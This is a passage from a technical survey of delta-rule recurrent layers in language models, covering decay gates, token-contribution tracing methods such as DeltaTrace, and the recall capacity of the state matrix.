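| | 4K | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| | 8K | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays | 4K | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in real essays | 1K | 85.2 | 64.4 | 86.6 |
| | 2K | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| | 4K | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

In repeated text, DeltaNet retains stored information even at twice its training length. The residuals for the repeated sentences soon fall to almost zero, so further repetitions barely change the matrix. Fading has no benefit here, and it leaves Gated DeltaNet about seven points behind DeltaNet at 8,000 tokens. Some of that gap may be noise, though, since Gated DeltaNet scores lower at 2,000 tokens than at 4,000.

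Real essays keep adding new content to the memory. DeltaNet has no decay, so this content accumulates in its matrix, and its accuracy on the hidden number falls to 18.6% at 4,000 tokens, compared with 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Memory is still limited with the gate. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet finds the number 29.6% of the time and Mamba-2 finds it 17.0% of the time.

Mamba-2's collapse in repeated text is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute it to overly fast decay and credit the delta rule with Gated DeltaNet's better retention. But the delta rule can't slow the decay, since it only adds erasure. The scores alone don't show whether the network learns gates closer to 1 when it has another way to remove stale content, or whether the needle fades just as fast in both models and Mamba-2 also has more crosstalk because its additive writes store every repetition again.

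On ordinary text, the gate contributes more than the delta rule. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 17.7 for DeltaNet, 16.6 for Mamba-2 and 16.4 for Gated DeltaNet. Adding the gate to DeltaNet lowered perplexity by 1.3, while the difference between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 was only about 0.1 before rounding. On six tasks that require finding facts in real documents, average accuracy was 26.2% for DeltaNet, 29.8% for Mamba-2 and 30.6% for Gated DeltaNet. Yang and colleagues suspect that update rules differ less on these tasks because small models make many repetition errors whatever the rule. Still, these results fit the view that language modelling benefits more from keeping the memory current than from replacing stored information exactly.

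### How fast the heads of Qwen3.8 fade

Work on speeding up large production models has made their gates public. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a long input into parts so that a GPU can process them at the same time. Each part needs the state left by the one before it. If a head's stored information fades quickly, that state depends almost entirely on recent tokens, so the program can compute it by starting from an empty matrix a short distance before the part begins.

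Lin and colleagues define a head's decay window as the number of recent tokens it takes for the product of its gates to fall below e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, 66.9% of the Gated DeltaNet heads in Qwen3.8-27B had windows shorter than 8,000 tokens. In the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the share was 80.7%.

A window of 8,000 tokens sounds longer than it is, because the tolerance is so strict. If the decay is constant and reaches e⁻¹⁰ after 8,192 tokens, then

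log α = −10/8,192 ≈ −0.00122, so α ≈ 0.9988

half-life = 0.693/0.00122 ≈ 570 tokens.

In the earlier example, the prompt gives a phone number and asks for it two thousand tokens later. A head with this half-life would retain about 9% of what it wrote, and most heads in both models fade faster than that on average. Their actual retention is even lower, because the windows reflect only the gates and not erasure by later writes. If the recurrent layers hold such a number over thousands of tokens, they must do so mainly in the third of heads that fade most slowly in the 27-billion-parameter model, or the slowest fifth in the larger one.

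Lin and colleagues also checked how much the windows depend on the text, using 24 inputs of 32,000 tokens. Some heads had consistently fast decay and others consistently slow decay, but the exact windows varied enough that *FlashQLA* recomputes them for each input. For this comparison, Lin and colleagues assumed constant decay at each head's median log-gate. A median ignores rare tokens with very low gates, so the estimate could miss a head that usually retains everything and occasionally clears its memory. Yang and colleagues had this behaviour in mind when they proposed the gate.

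### Running a model with only its recent writes

Gate values alone don't show whether the faint remainder of old content affects the output. One test is to discard it. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SuffixReplay, a system that does this to save storage. When two requests begin with the same text, a server can reuse the attention layers' KV cache up to any point, but it can't return S to its value at an earlier token. SuffixReplay saves a sample of the vectors entering the recurrent layers, then rebuilds each state from an empty matrix using only the most recent vectors in the sample.

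The sample contains the last four tokens of every 64, so 16 saved inputs are spread over the last 256 tokens, and 128 over about the last 2,000. The table shows what share of its normal-run score each model kept, averaged over LongBench question answering on long documents and RULER.

| Model | Inputs replayed | Long-document questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16 | 95.6% | 94.2% |
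| | 128 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-FP8 | 16 | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | 128 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 16 | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| | 128 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| | 512 | 95.9% | 91.4% |

The larger Qwen model kept its full score on RULER's needle tasks with only 16 replayed inputs. It can therefore find a distant needle without whatever information its recurrent states normally hold about that needle. The attention layers still had their complete KV cache and could supply the answer.

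This is stronger evidence about what the output depends on than about what the state has lost. A slow head might have kept the needle even if the output didn't depend on that copy. The replayed vectors also come from the original run over the full text, so they may already include information that earlier attention layers fetched from far back in the text.

Olmo Hybrid relies much more on older writes. On a RULER task that follows chains of variable assignments through 16,000 tokens, it kept 38.5% of its normal score with 16 inputs, 71.9% with 128 and 91.8% with 512. Going from 128 to 512 adds only inputs from roughly 2,000 to 8,000 tokens back, so writes at that distance affect its answers. Both model families mix Gated DeltaNet and attention layers in the same ratio, and the experiment doesn't establish why they differ.

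A model without attention layers can store a needle only in its recurrent state. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, a pure Gated DeltaNet, in *SpectralShift*. For each head, they multiplied the transition matrices between the needle and the question and computed the singular values of the product, which give the fraction that survives along each direction of the key space. They then counted the directions that kept at least e⁻¹, or 37%. Over 6,535 tokens, 18 heads had at least one such direction, with 1,036 directions in all. Over 26,195 tokens, 15 heads did, with 984 directions in all.

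The surviving directions are therefore concentrated in a few heads, with around 60 in each. A shared gate would produce this pattern, because a fast gate removes all of its head's directions together. Quadrupling the distance also removed few of the surviving directions, so heads that retain information for 6,500 tokens mostly seem able to retain it for 26,000.

Surviving directions help the model recall a needle only if the needle's key lies at least partly in them. On average, only about 10% of the key's squared length did, and the model found 8.6% of needles in the 8,000-token setting. When Liu, Hu and colleagues rescaled the weights that compute α, the number of surviving directions rose to 1,308, the share of the key's squared length in them rose to 15%, and the model found 32.9% of needles. In the 32,000-token setting, the share of needles found rose from 10.1% to 30.5%. The gates the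 model had learned therefore caused part of the poor recall.

Before training a model on longer texts, a method based on this shrinks the differences among the weights that compute α, multiplying them by the square root of the ratio of old to new length. This makes some gates slower and others faster, so some heads can still clear their memory quickly. A model extended from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens this way scored 45.8 on RULER at the new length, against 40.6 with ordinary further training. In an extension to 64,000 tokens with twice as much training, the advantage was only two points, 48.4 against 46.4, which suggests that gates can adapt without this adjustment given enough long text.

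### Gates that learn not to fade

Training on a task that penalizes all forgetting produces very different gates in the same layer. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single-layer models to reproduce sequences of up to thousands of random tokens. They froze the state once reproduction began, so decay occurred only while the model read the source. They computed each head's half-life from the average of log α over the source.

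In Gated DeltaNet, every half-life exceeded 10⁹ tokens. At that rate a head loses less than three millionths of its content over a source of 4,096 tokens. Setting α to exactly 1 left copying accuracy unchanged, at 88.0%. Gated linear attention, which has one gate per head but no delta rule, learned half-lives of about 200,000 tokens in nearly all heads.

The softplus formula makes long half-lives easy to reach. With a = 0, a half-life of 10⁹ tokens requires z to be about −21. The short windows in Qwen3.8 therefore come from training on its data, in a model whose attention layers can take over long-range lookup, rather than from Gated DeltaNet itself. Copying random tokens is an extreme case because every token matters equally and none goes out of date, so it doesn't show that slower gates would improve a language model.

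### One gate per channel

Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single α_t with one decay gate for each of the d_k key channels. Let D_t be the diagonal matrix with these gates on its diagonal. The update becomes

S_t = S_{t−1} D_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

Each column of S now shrinks at its own rate, so a head can keep some channels for thousands of tokens and clear others immediately. If all the gates are equal, the update is the same as Gated DeltaNet's.

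Decay now changes which key best retrieves a pair, as well as how strongly the pair is stored. Suppose the memory holds v under the key (0.6, 0.8), and one step of decay has gates of 1 and 0.1. The outer product v kᵀ becomes v times (0.6, 0.08). The original key, which returned v before the decay, now returns 0.42 v, while the query (1, 0) still returns 0.6 v. The best-matching query has moved most of the way to (1, 0), although no token wrote anything. Individual channels also take on distinct roles in the memory because each has its own decay rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet applies the same decay to all of them.

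After a write, the readout at the current key is (1 − β_t) S_{t−1} D_t k_t + β_t v_t, so a write with β_t = 1 still replaces the old value completely. The old value here is the decayed readout, S_{t−1} D_t k_t. It can point in a different direction from the readout at the same key one step earlier, because uneven decay changes the proportions of the stored values in the readout as well as its size.

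In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying models, these gates split into two groups. In Kimi Delta Attention, 43.7% of channels had half-lives below one token, and most of those kept at most about a hundred-millionth of their content per step. Nearly all the others retained at least 95.8% of theirs over 4,096 tokens. This left about 72 of each head's 128 channels for storage. Setting all gates to 1 reduced copying accuracy from 48.5% to 0.4%, so the trained network depended on the fast decay and couldn't simply use the extra channels for storage.

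The update does not force this outcome, since equal gates near 1 would have reproduced Gated DeltaNet's result. Lindqvist and Orvieto, who measured one training run per model, describe it as a failure to learn long retention. Among their 340-million-parameter language models with recurrent layers, Kimi Delta Attention performed best overall. *Linear Attention Architectures* compared 350-million-parameter models and also found the lowest validation loss with this layer.

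### Separate gates for erasing and writing

*Gated DeltaNet-2* keeps the per-channel decay and splits β_t in two. An erase gate b_t has one number for each key channel, and a write gate w_t has one for each value channel. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the update is

S_t = S_{t−1} D_t (I − (b_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (w_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ.

The layer can delete an association without writing a new one by setting b_t to 1 and w_t to 0 throughout. Setting b_t to 0 and w_t to 1 instead makes it add a value without erasing, as linear attention does. *REWY* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the whole family as one recurrence with different gates. Multiplying each new state by k_t shows how the gates affect the replacement of an old value with a new one.

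| Layer | Decay | Erase gate | Write gate | Readout at k after the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | none | β | β | (1 − β) S k + β v |
| Gated DeltaNet | one number | β | β | (1 − β) α S k + β v |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per key channel | β | β | (1 − β) S D k + β v |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | one per key channel | one per key channel | one per value channel | S D ((1 − b) ⊙ k) + w ⊙ v |

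In the first three layers, β = 1 guarantees that the readout equals v. In Gated DeltaNet-2 the guarantee holds only if both gates are 1 in every channel that matters. Otherwise the readout contains whatever the memory returns for the part of the key that the erase gate left out.

That remainder can be content the key didn't return before, so a partial erase can create new crosstalk. Suppose the decay gates are 1 and the memory holds only a value u under the key (0.8, −0.6). The current key (0.6, 0.8) is at right angles to that key and returns nothing, so the first three layers would have nothing to erase. With an erase gate of (1, 0), Gated DeltaNet-2 reads the memory with (0.6, 0) and gets 0.48 u. It subtracts this at the current key, which then returns the new value minus 0.48 u.

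Even with a write gate, the layer can't replace only part of a stored value, because erasure affects every value channel equally. If b_t is 1 and the write gate is 0 in some value channel, that channel of the readout becomes zero.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* reports better overall results than Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, with the clearest gains on needle tests that include several competing keys. The extra freedom evidently helps a network separate associations, even though reading a key immediately after a write may no longer return the value just written.

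## Tracing one token's contribution through later updates

Decay shrinks a stored key-value pair, and later writes erase parts of it. Suppose a prompt gives Anna's phone number and a head reads from its state matrix two thousand tokens later. There are two exact ways to split the state into contributions from individual tokens, and they can give completely different answers for how much of the readout comes from the token that carried the number.

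### Surviving writes and residual writes

Let A_t stand for the transition matrix α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ), so that the update is S_t = S_{t−1} A_t + β_t v_t k_tᵀ. Replacing S_{t−1} by its own update, and continuing back to the empty matrix, gives

S_t = Σ_i β_i v_i k_iᵀ A_{i+1} A_{i+2} … A_t

where i runs from 1 to t. Each term is one token's write, multiplied by the transition matrix of every later token. Liu and colleagues start from this form when they argue that SuffixReplay can drop old inputs.

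The transition matrices multiply from the right, on the key's side, so they change the key in each term but leave the value v_i unchanged. The surviving key h_i is given by h_iᵀ = k_iᵀ A_{i+1} … A_t. In the earlier example with k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1, the second write turns the first key into h_1 = k_1 − 0.6 k_2 = (0.64, −0.48), which is orthogonal to k_2.

The other split assigns each erasure to the token that causes it. The update is also

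S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + u_t k_tᵀ, with u_t = β_t(v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t)

and unrolling this version gives

S_t = Σ_i (α_{i+1} … α_t) u_i k_iᵀ.

The vector u_i is the residual at token i times the write strength. The layer adds u_i k_iᵀ to the decayed matrix at that step, and only decay changes this term afterwards. In the same example, u_1 = v_1 = (3, 1) and u_2 = v_2 − 0.6 v_1 = (−1.8, 1.4). The general recurrence of Zhang and colleagues extends this split to Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, where uneven decay also changes the key's direction.

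Without decay, this second form matches the key-value form of trained linear layers mentioned in the introduction, with starting weights of zero and the vectors u_i as the error signals. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, remark that in this form "nothing is forgotten". In DeltaNet, u_1 likewise stays in the sum unchanged however many tokens follow, and an overwritten value disappears from the readout only because later terms cancel it. The paper also notes that the decomposition isn't unique. We therefore can't determine each token's contribution from the final matrix alone.

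### Pseudo-values in the training algorithm

Training code already computes the residual writes. Processing tokens one at a time is slow on a GPU, and keeping a separate state matrix for every token would take too much memory. To avoid both, Yang and colleagues rewrote u_t for DeltaNet without the matrix:

u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} (k_iᵀ k_t) u_i)

u_t is called a "pseudo" value because plain linear attention over the original keys gives DeltaNet's output when u_t replaces v_t.

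Each pseudo-value depends on all earlier ones, so the algorithm cuts the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens. Within a chunk it first computes pseudo-values ũ_i as if the chunk had started from an empty matrix. It then computes vectors w_i by the same formula, with keys in place of values:

w_i = β_i (k_i − Σ_{j<i} (k_jᵀ k_i) w_j)

If S_0 is the state at the start of the chunk, the true residual write is u_i = ũ_i − S_0 w_i. The subtracted term corrects for what the matrix already held. The equations for all tokens in a chunk form one triangular system, which the algorithm solves with a few matrix multiplications. A researcher can therefore take a trained model's residual writes from the algorithm's intermediate results. Yang and colleagues later added the decay gates to this algorithm for Gated DeltaNet.

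Pseudo-values are a convenient way to compute the state, but their use in the training code doesn't make them the right measure of a token's contribution.

### Two writes to the same key

Suppose a text gives Anna's number as 4 and later corrects it to 7. The layer writes v_1 and then v_2 under the same key k, with β = 1 and no decay, and the final state is v_2 kᵀ.

In the first split, token 1's write passes through I − kkᵀ, which removes everything along k, so token 1 contributes zero and token 2 contributes v_2. In the second split, token 1 contributes u_1 = v_1 and token 2 contributes u_2 = v_2 − v_1. The contributions add up to v_2 in both splits.

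The surviving writes measure how much of each token's own value remains in the matrix. They also give the exact effect of changing v_i by any amount while holding every key, gate and other value fixed, because the readout is linear in the values. In this example, replacing 4 with 5 leaves the readout unchanged.

The residual writes show what the layer added to the matrix at each step, but they are a poor guide to what the state would have been without one of them. Deleting u_1 kᵀ from the sum leaves v_2 − v_1 under the key. But if the layer had never written v_1, the update at token 2 would have had nothing to erase, and the state would still be v_2 kᵀ.

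To find the effect of skipping one token's write, we need parts of both splits. Suppose something changes the state after token i by a matrix E, while all later keys, values and gates stay the same. The later writes are then identical in the two runs and cancel in the difference, which at token t is

E A_{i+1} A_{i+2} … A_t.

If the layer applies the decay at token i but skips the erasure and the write, E is −u_i k_iᵀ, so the lost contribution is the residual write multiplied by all later transition matrices. In the example, that contribution is zero for token 1 and v_2 − v_1 for token 2, because without the second write the matrix would still return v_1.

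| Question about the final readout for k | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the token's value does it contain? | 0 | v_2 | v_2 |
| What did the layer add at that token? | v_1 | v_2 − v_1 | v_2 |
| What would be lost if the layer had skipped that write? | 0 | v_2 − v_1 | v_2 − v_1 |

The last row doesn't add up to the readout, because the effect of skipping one write depends on whether the other is present.

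The formula for E also shows that a disturbance to the state can't grow by itself when keys have length one, α is at most 1 and β is between 0 and 2, because no transition matrix then lengthens any vector. A disturbance can still grow if it changes the inputs of later layers, because their keys and gates then change too.

### Implied token-to-token weights

Reading the first split with a query q_t turns it into a weighted sum of values, as in attention:

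o_t = Σ_i a_{t,i} v_i, with a_{t,i} = β_i k_iᵀ A_{i+1} … A_t q_t.

Yang and colleagues derive these weights for DeltaNet and suggest that they might interest people who study how recurrent networks work. Their formula for a single weight omits β_i, though their matrix version includes it. They don't train with the full table of weights, because calculating it directly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per token.

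For a single query there is a cheap way to get them, working backwards from the newest token. Start with z = q_t. At each token i, the weight is β_i k_iᵀ z. Then replace z by

A_i z = α_i (z − β_i (k_iᵀ z) k_i)

and go on to the token before. Each step removes from the query some of its overlap with a later key, and an older token is compared only with what remains. If the newest key equals the query and its β is 1, nothing remains, and every older token has weight zero.

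In softmax attention, other tokens affect a token's weight only through the division that makes the weights sum to 1. In a delta-rule layer, a token's weight depends on every key between the token and the query. It can also be negative, and the weights need not sum to 1. The two overlapping keys give the following weights.

| Query | Weight on v_1 | Weight on v_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_1 = (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
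| k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.48 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The last query is at right angles to k_1, so an additive memory would give v_1 no weight. The delta rule gives it −0.48, because token 2's update subtracted some of v_1 when it corrected the readout at k_2. The negative weight therefore means that a later update subtracted too much of v_1 for this query. It doesn't necessarily mean that the text at token 1 is evidence against anything.

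These are not quite weights on tokens either, because the convolution has already mixed four tokens into each value. The same problem arose in work on Mamba, an earlier recurrent layer with a decaying state and no delta rule. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrote the layer's core recurrence as attention but left out the components around it. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) added the convolution, the activation function, the output gate and, for Mamba-2, the normalisation. Their version gave better explanations than the narrower one on both images and text.

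Their treatment of SiLU shows a limit of such a formula. They treat the sigmoid factor in SiLU(x) as a weight on x, which is exact for the run in question. At x = 2, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If x falls to 1, keeping the weight fixed gives 0.88, but the true output is 0.73 because the sigmoid has changed as well. Keys and gates in a delta-rule layer cause the same problem on a larger scale. Both Mamba papers cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper "Attention is not Explanation", whose title applies here at least as much as to softmax attention.

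### How fast later writes erase a pair

The weights make it possible to calculate forgetting by overwriting alone, with α = 1. Suppose the layer stores a value at full strength under a key k, and then makes n further writes under random keys of length one, each with write strength β. The matrix k_j k_jᵀ for a random key has the average I/d_k, since its diagonal sums to 1 and no direction is special. Each write therefore multiplies the expected weight at the original key by 1 − β/d_k, and after n writes

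expected weight = (1 − β/d_k)ⁿ.

With d_k = 128 this gives the following.

| Write strength β | After 128 writes | After 500 writes | After 2,000 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2% | practically nothing |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 68% | 21% |

At β = 1 the weight halves about every 88 writes, much faster than it would from the decay gates alone in most Qwen3.8 heads. If keys were random, a head would have to write very weakly at nearly every token to keep Anna's number for two thousand tokens.

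Some of the loss at the original key occurs because later writes change the surviving key's direction. At β = 1, the expected squared length of the surviving key after 128 writes is also 37%, so its length is about 0.6. A query pointing along the surviving key would return the old value with a weight of about 0.6 instead of 0.37. But the model would have to produce that query, and its direction depends on all the writes in between.

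Trained keys aren't random. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, examined the keys in one layer of a pretrained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters. They summed k_i k_iᵀ over the tokens to get a matrix whose eigenvectors and eigenvalues show how the keys are spread across directions. The eigenvectors lay fairly close to individual key channels, whereas keys drawn evenly from all directions would have favoured no channel.

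Keys that are spread unevenly across dimensions can make overwriting much faster or much slower. Suppose all later keys are random within the same 16 of the 128 dimensions, with β = 1. After 128 writes, a pair whose key lies in those 16 dimensions keeps (15/16)¹²⁸, or 0.03%, of its weight, while a pair whose key lies in the other 112 dimensions keeps all of it.

Trained networks seem to protect some directions. *SpectralShift* found long-lived directions in the slowest heads of a pure Gated DeltaNet, and random keys at full strength would have erased every one of them many times over. We can't tell from this measurement whether the network's keys avoid those directions or whether it sets β close to zero at most tokens.

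### What a trace with fixed keys and gates leaves out

All these calculations treat the keys, write strengths and decay gates as fixed. In a real model, changing an early word changes them too. The word's own vector determines its key, value, β and α. It also affects the keys and values of the next three tokens through the convolution. The readouts then change the vectors that enter the next layer, and those vectors can alter the keys and gates of any later token in that layer.

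In the example with two numbers for Anna, changing the name in the second sentence to Bob stops the second write from erasing the first, provided Bob's key is at right angles to Anna's. A query for Anna then returns 4 instead of 7. The fixed weights from the original text gave the value 4 a weight of zero. They don't show that 4 would return, because this happens through a change in another token's key.

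Ordinary backpropagation follows the paths through keys and gates, but the derivatives it computes describe very small changes around one point. Replacing a word is a large change that alters many multiplied quantities at once. For example, if two numbers go from 2 and 3 to 4 and 5, their product rises by 14, from 6 to 20, but the derivatives at the end point give an estimate of 2 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 18.

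### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) handles such changes by running the model twice, once on the original prompt and once on a reference prompt in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces each token under study. Both runs score the same stored response, including any written reasoning, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. DeltaTrace then divides the difference between the two scores among the replaced tokens. A token with a positive share supports the response relative to the reference, and a token with a negative share opposes it.

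The method works backwards from the score difference, as backpropagation does, but uses average slopes between the two runs instead of derivatives at one of them. For an operation with a single input, the average slope is the change in output divided by the change in input. For a product of two inputs, the method multiplies each input's change by the other input's average across the two runs. In the example above, the first number contributes 2 × 4 = 8 and the second contributes 2 × 3 = 6, which add up to the actual change of 14.

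The Gated DeltaNet rule covers the whole recurrence. Let T_t = α_t S_{t−1} be the decayed state and r_t = v_t − T_t k_t the residual, so that u_t = β_t r_t. Mark quantities from the reference run with ° and write Δ for original minus reference. Then

ΔT_t = α_t ΔS_{t−1} + Δα_t S°_{t−1}

Δr_t = Δv_t − ΔT_t k_t − T°_t Δk_t

Δu_t = β_t Δr_t + Δβ_t r°_t

ΔS_t = ΔT_t + Δu_t k_tᵀ + u°_t Δk_tᵀ

Δo_t = ΔS_t q_t + S°_t Δq_t.

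Each line is exact, and together they express a change in the readout in terms of changes in values, keys, queries and both gates. The key appears twice because it determines both what the layer erases and where it writes. When only the second name changes from Anna to Bob, the rule correctly attributes the whole change in the readout for Anna to the change in that name's key.

Swapping the roles of the two runs gives another equally exact set of equations that divides the credit differently. Liang and colleagues average the two within each layer, which is a reasonable convention for sharing effects that two changes produce jointly. They then trace the shares back through the convolution and the earlier layers to the words of the prompt. The shares always add up to the measured score difference, but the division isn't unique.

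### How well the scores predict deletions

The comparison method is FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It measures how much a layer's output vector would shrink without one token's contribution, then combines these measurements across layers. If the model reasons before it answers, FlashTrace first finds the reasoning tokens that matter to the answer, then traces them back to the prompt. Its scores are never negative. Pan and colleagues describe them as the amount of a token's information that reaches the output rather than as a direct causal effect, and use deletion tests to check that the two agree.

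In these tests, the evaluator masks the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and rescores the response after each step. RISE is the area under the resulting curve. A low value means the score fell early, so the ranking put influential tokens first. MAS, for which lower is also better, adds a penalty when the fall in the score doesn't match the share of credit removed so far.

Liang and colleagues compared FlashTrace and DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. They also measured recall, the percentage of the known evidence that appears among the top-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, recall is the percentage of questions for which a method found every supporting fact. The table shows selected results,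 with FlashTrace first in each cell.

| Task | RISE | MAS | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test, 2 keys requested | 0.098 / 0.100 | 0.255 / 0.131 | 52.9 / 71.9 |
| Needle test, 8 keys requested | 0.370 / 0.403 | 0.439 / 0.589 | 10.7 / 14.6 |
| Needle test, 8 values of one key | 0.251 / 0.221 | 0.326 / 0.299 | 22.3 / 26.4 |
| Variable tracking, 2 steps | 0.151 / 0.110 | 0.222 / 0.130 | 67.8 / 94.2 |
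| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 0.154 / 0.156 | 0.231 / 0.204 | 81.9 / 94.2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.215 / 0.147 | 0.313 / 0.237 | 58.3 / 95.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.378 / 0.264 | 0.484 / 0.337 | none |

DeltaTrace had the higher RISE on all three needle tests that request several keys, and narrowly on the longest variable-tracking task. The deletion scores also favour it partly by design. The tests replace tokens with an end-of-sequence marker until the whole prompt is masked, and DeltaTrace uses that fully masked prompt as its reference. It therefore divides up the same score difference that the tests remove step by step, while FlashTrace uses no reference. Recall doesn't have this bias, and DeltaTrace had better recall on every task with annotated evidence. But recall measures agreement with the evidence that the task's designers marked, which the model may not have used.

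The tests can't confirm the negative scores either. Masking a token that opposes the response should raise the response's score, but the evaluator keeps the curve from rising.

It is also unclear how much of the result depends on the Gated DeltaNet rule. On Qwen3-8B, which has only softmax attention, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on RISE in 10 of the 13 tasks and on MAS in 11, a similar margin to that on the hybrid model. Pan and colleagues had developed FlashTrace for softmax attention and tested it on two such models, so the hybrid was outside its original setting. The experiment supports using DeltaTrace to rank prompt tokens, but it did not separately check whether DeltaTrace divides credit correctly inside a state matrix.

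The shares also depend on the reference. At a masked position, the layer still computes a key, a value and both gates for the end-of-sequence marker, and still updates S. A model could sensibly learn to use the decay gate to clear its memory at the end of a document, in which case a prompt full of these markers would clear the state repeatedly. Part of a word's DeltaTrace score would then come from removing a marker that erases memory, and a different replacement token could change the score.

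## How many associations the matrix can hold

If a head's keys have 128 numbers each, at most 128 keys can be orthogonal to one another. Yet a DeltaNet layer with eight such heads, trained specifically for recall, correctly returned 3,442 of the 4,096 values it had to store. Orthogonal keys let a head return a value exactly, but the recall test only requires a readout good enough to pick the right answer from a list. Models trained on ordinary text recall far less than this layer, so the size of the matrix is often not what limits them.

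### Exact storage ends at d_k pairs

A matrix can return every value exactly if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The keys don't have to be orthogonal, as the earlier example with two tilted keys shows. A space of d_k dimensions has at most d_k linearly independent keys. Any further key is a weighted sum of those keys, so their values determine what the matrix returns for it. For example, a matrix that returns v_1 for (1, 0) and v_2 for (0, 1) must return 0.6 v_1 + 0.8 v_2 for (0.6, 0.8), whatever value is paired with that key in the text.

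With simple addition, crosstalk becomes severe well before this limit. Two random keys of length one in 128 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√128, or 0.09, in either direction. Suppose an additive memory holds 101 pairs with values of equal length, and the query equals the first key. The readout is v_1 plus 100 other values, each with a random weight of about 0.09. Independent contributions add by their squares, so the noise has a length of about

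√(100/128) ≈ 0.88

times the length of v_1. If a later layer needed the vector v_1 itself, this readout would be a poor substitute.

### Picking the answer from a vocabulary

A language model's final task is easier, because it only has to choose one token from a fixed vocabulary. The readout must match the right candidate better than any other, which it can do even with a lot of noise. The noise is spread over all 128 value dimensions, so only a small part of it points towards any one candidate.

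If each candidate has a random value vector of length one and is scored by its dot product with the readout, the right candidate scores about 1. For a wrong candidate, each of the n stored pairs contributes the product of two random overlaps, about 1/√d_k between keys and 1/√d_v between values. The total is typically about √(n/(d_k d_v)), which is 0.08 for 100 pairs in a 128 by 128 matrix. Among 4,096 candidates, the highest wrong score is about four times that, or 0.32, which is far below 1.

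In general, the highest of V random scores is about √(2 ln V) times the typical one. The best wrong candidate therefore catches up with the right one at roughly

n = d_k d_v / (2 ln V).

With 4,096 candidates, a single 128 by 128 head that stores nearly 1,000 pairs should return the right answer about half the time. The number of pairs it can store at this accuracy is proportional to the number of entries in the matrix and falls only slowly as the vocabulary grows. If several heads store the same pairs, their scores add up, and capacity is proportional to the total number of entries in all their matrices.

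### One pair for every 32 entries

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this capacity in single-layer models on MQAR, with the queries scattered among filler tokens. Half of the 8,192 vocabulary tokens serve as keys and half as values. The pairings change with each sequence, so a model can't learn them during training.

Linear attention and DeltaNet both retrieved about one pair for every 32 state entries, at state sizes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. With a vocabulary four times as large, linear attention retrieved one pair for every 36 entries. The estimate above gives 33 and 39 entries per pair. This agreement is closer than expected, because the estimate assumes random keys and a trained network can learn better ones.

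Lindqvist and Orvieto varied linear attention from 1 to 16 heads and from 270,000 to 4.4 million parameters. They also tried keys four times as long as the values, and values four times as long as the keys. Most versions retrieved about the same number of pairs when the number of state entries was fixed. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as it should if crosstalk accumulates. Softmax attention solved every setting in the comparison. Gated layers learned more slowly than ungated ones but gradually approached their results.

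They then trained a layer of the size used in their language models, with eight 128-by-128 heads, or 131,072 state entries. At one retrieved pair per 36 state entries, the layer should retrieve about 3,600 pairs. With 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and linear attention 3,018. Even if the pairs were divided among the eight heads, there would be only 1,024 orthogonal key directions, so thousands of these pairs must have had overlapping keys.

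Copying random tokens, as in the experiment on gates described earlier, gave a similar ratio of about one correctly copied token for every 30 state entries. The model receives the correct previous tokens at each step, but the text contains no separate keys, so the layer must build them from neighbouring tokens. The delta-rule layers copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, compared with 0.88 times for plain linear attention. This fits the delta rule's tendency to favour recent pairs. Overall, however, the large layers did almost equally well, with DeltaNet copying 3,701 of 4,096 tokens correctly and linear attention copying 3,743.

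### What ordinary training leaves unused

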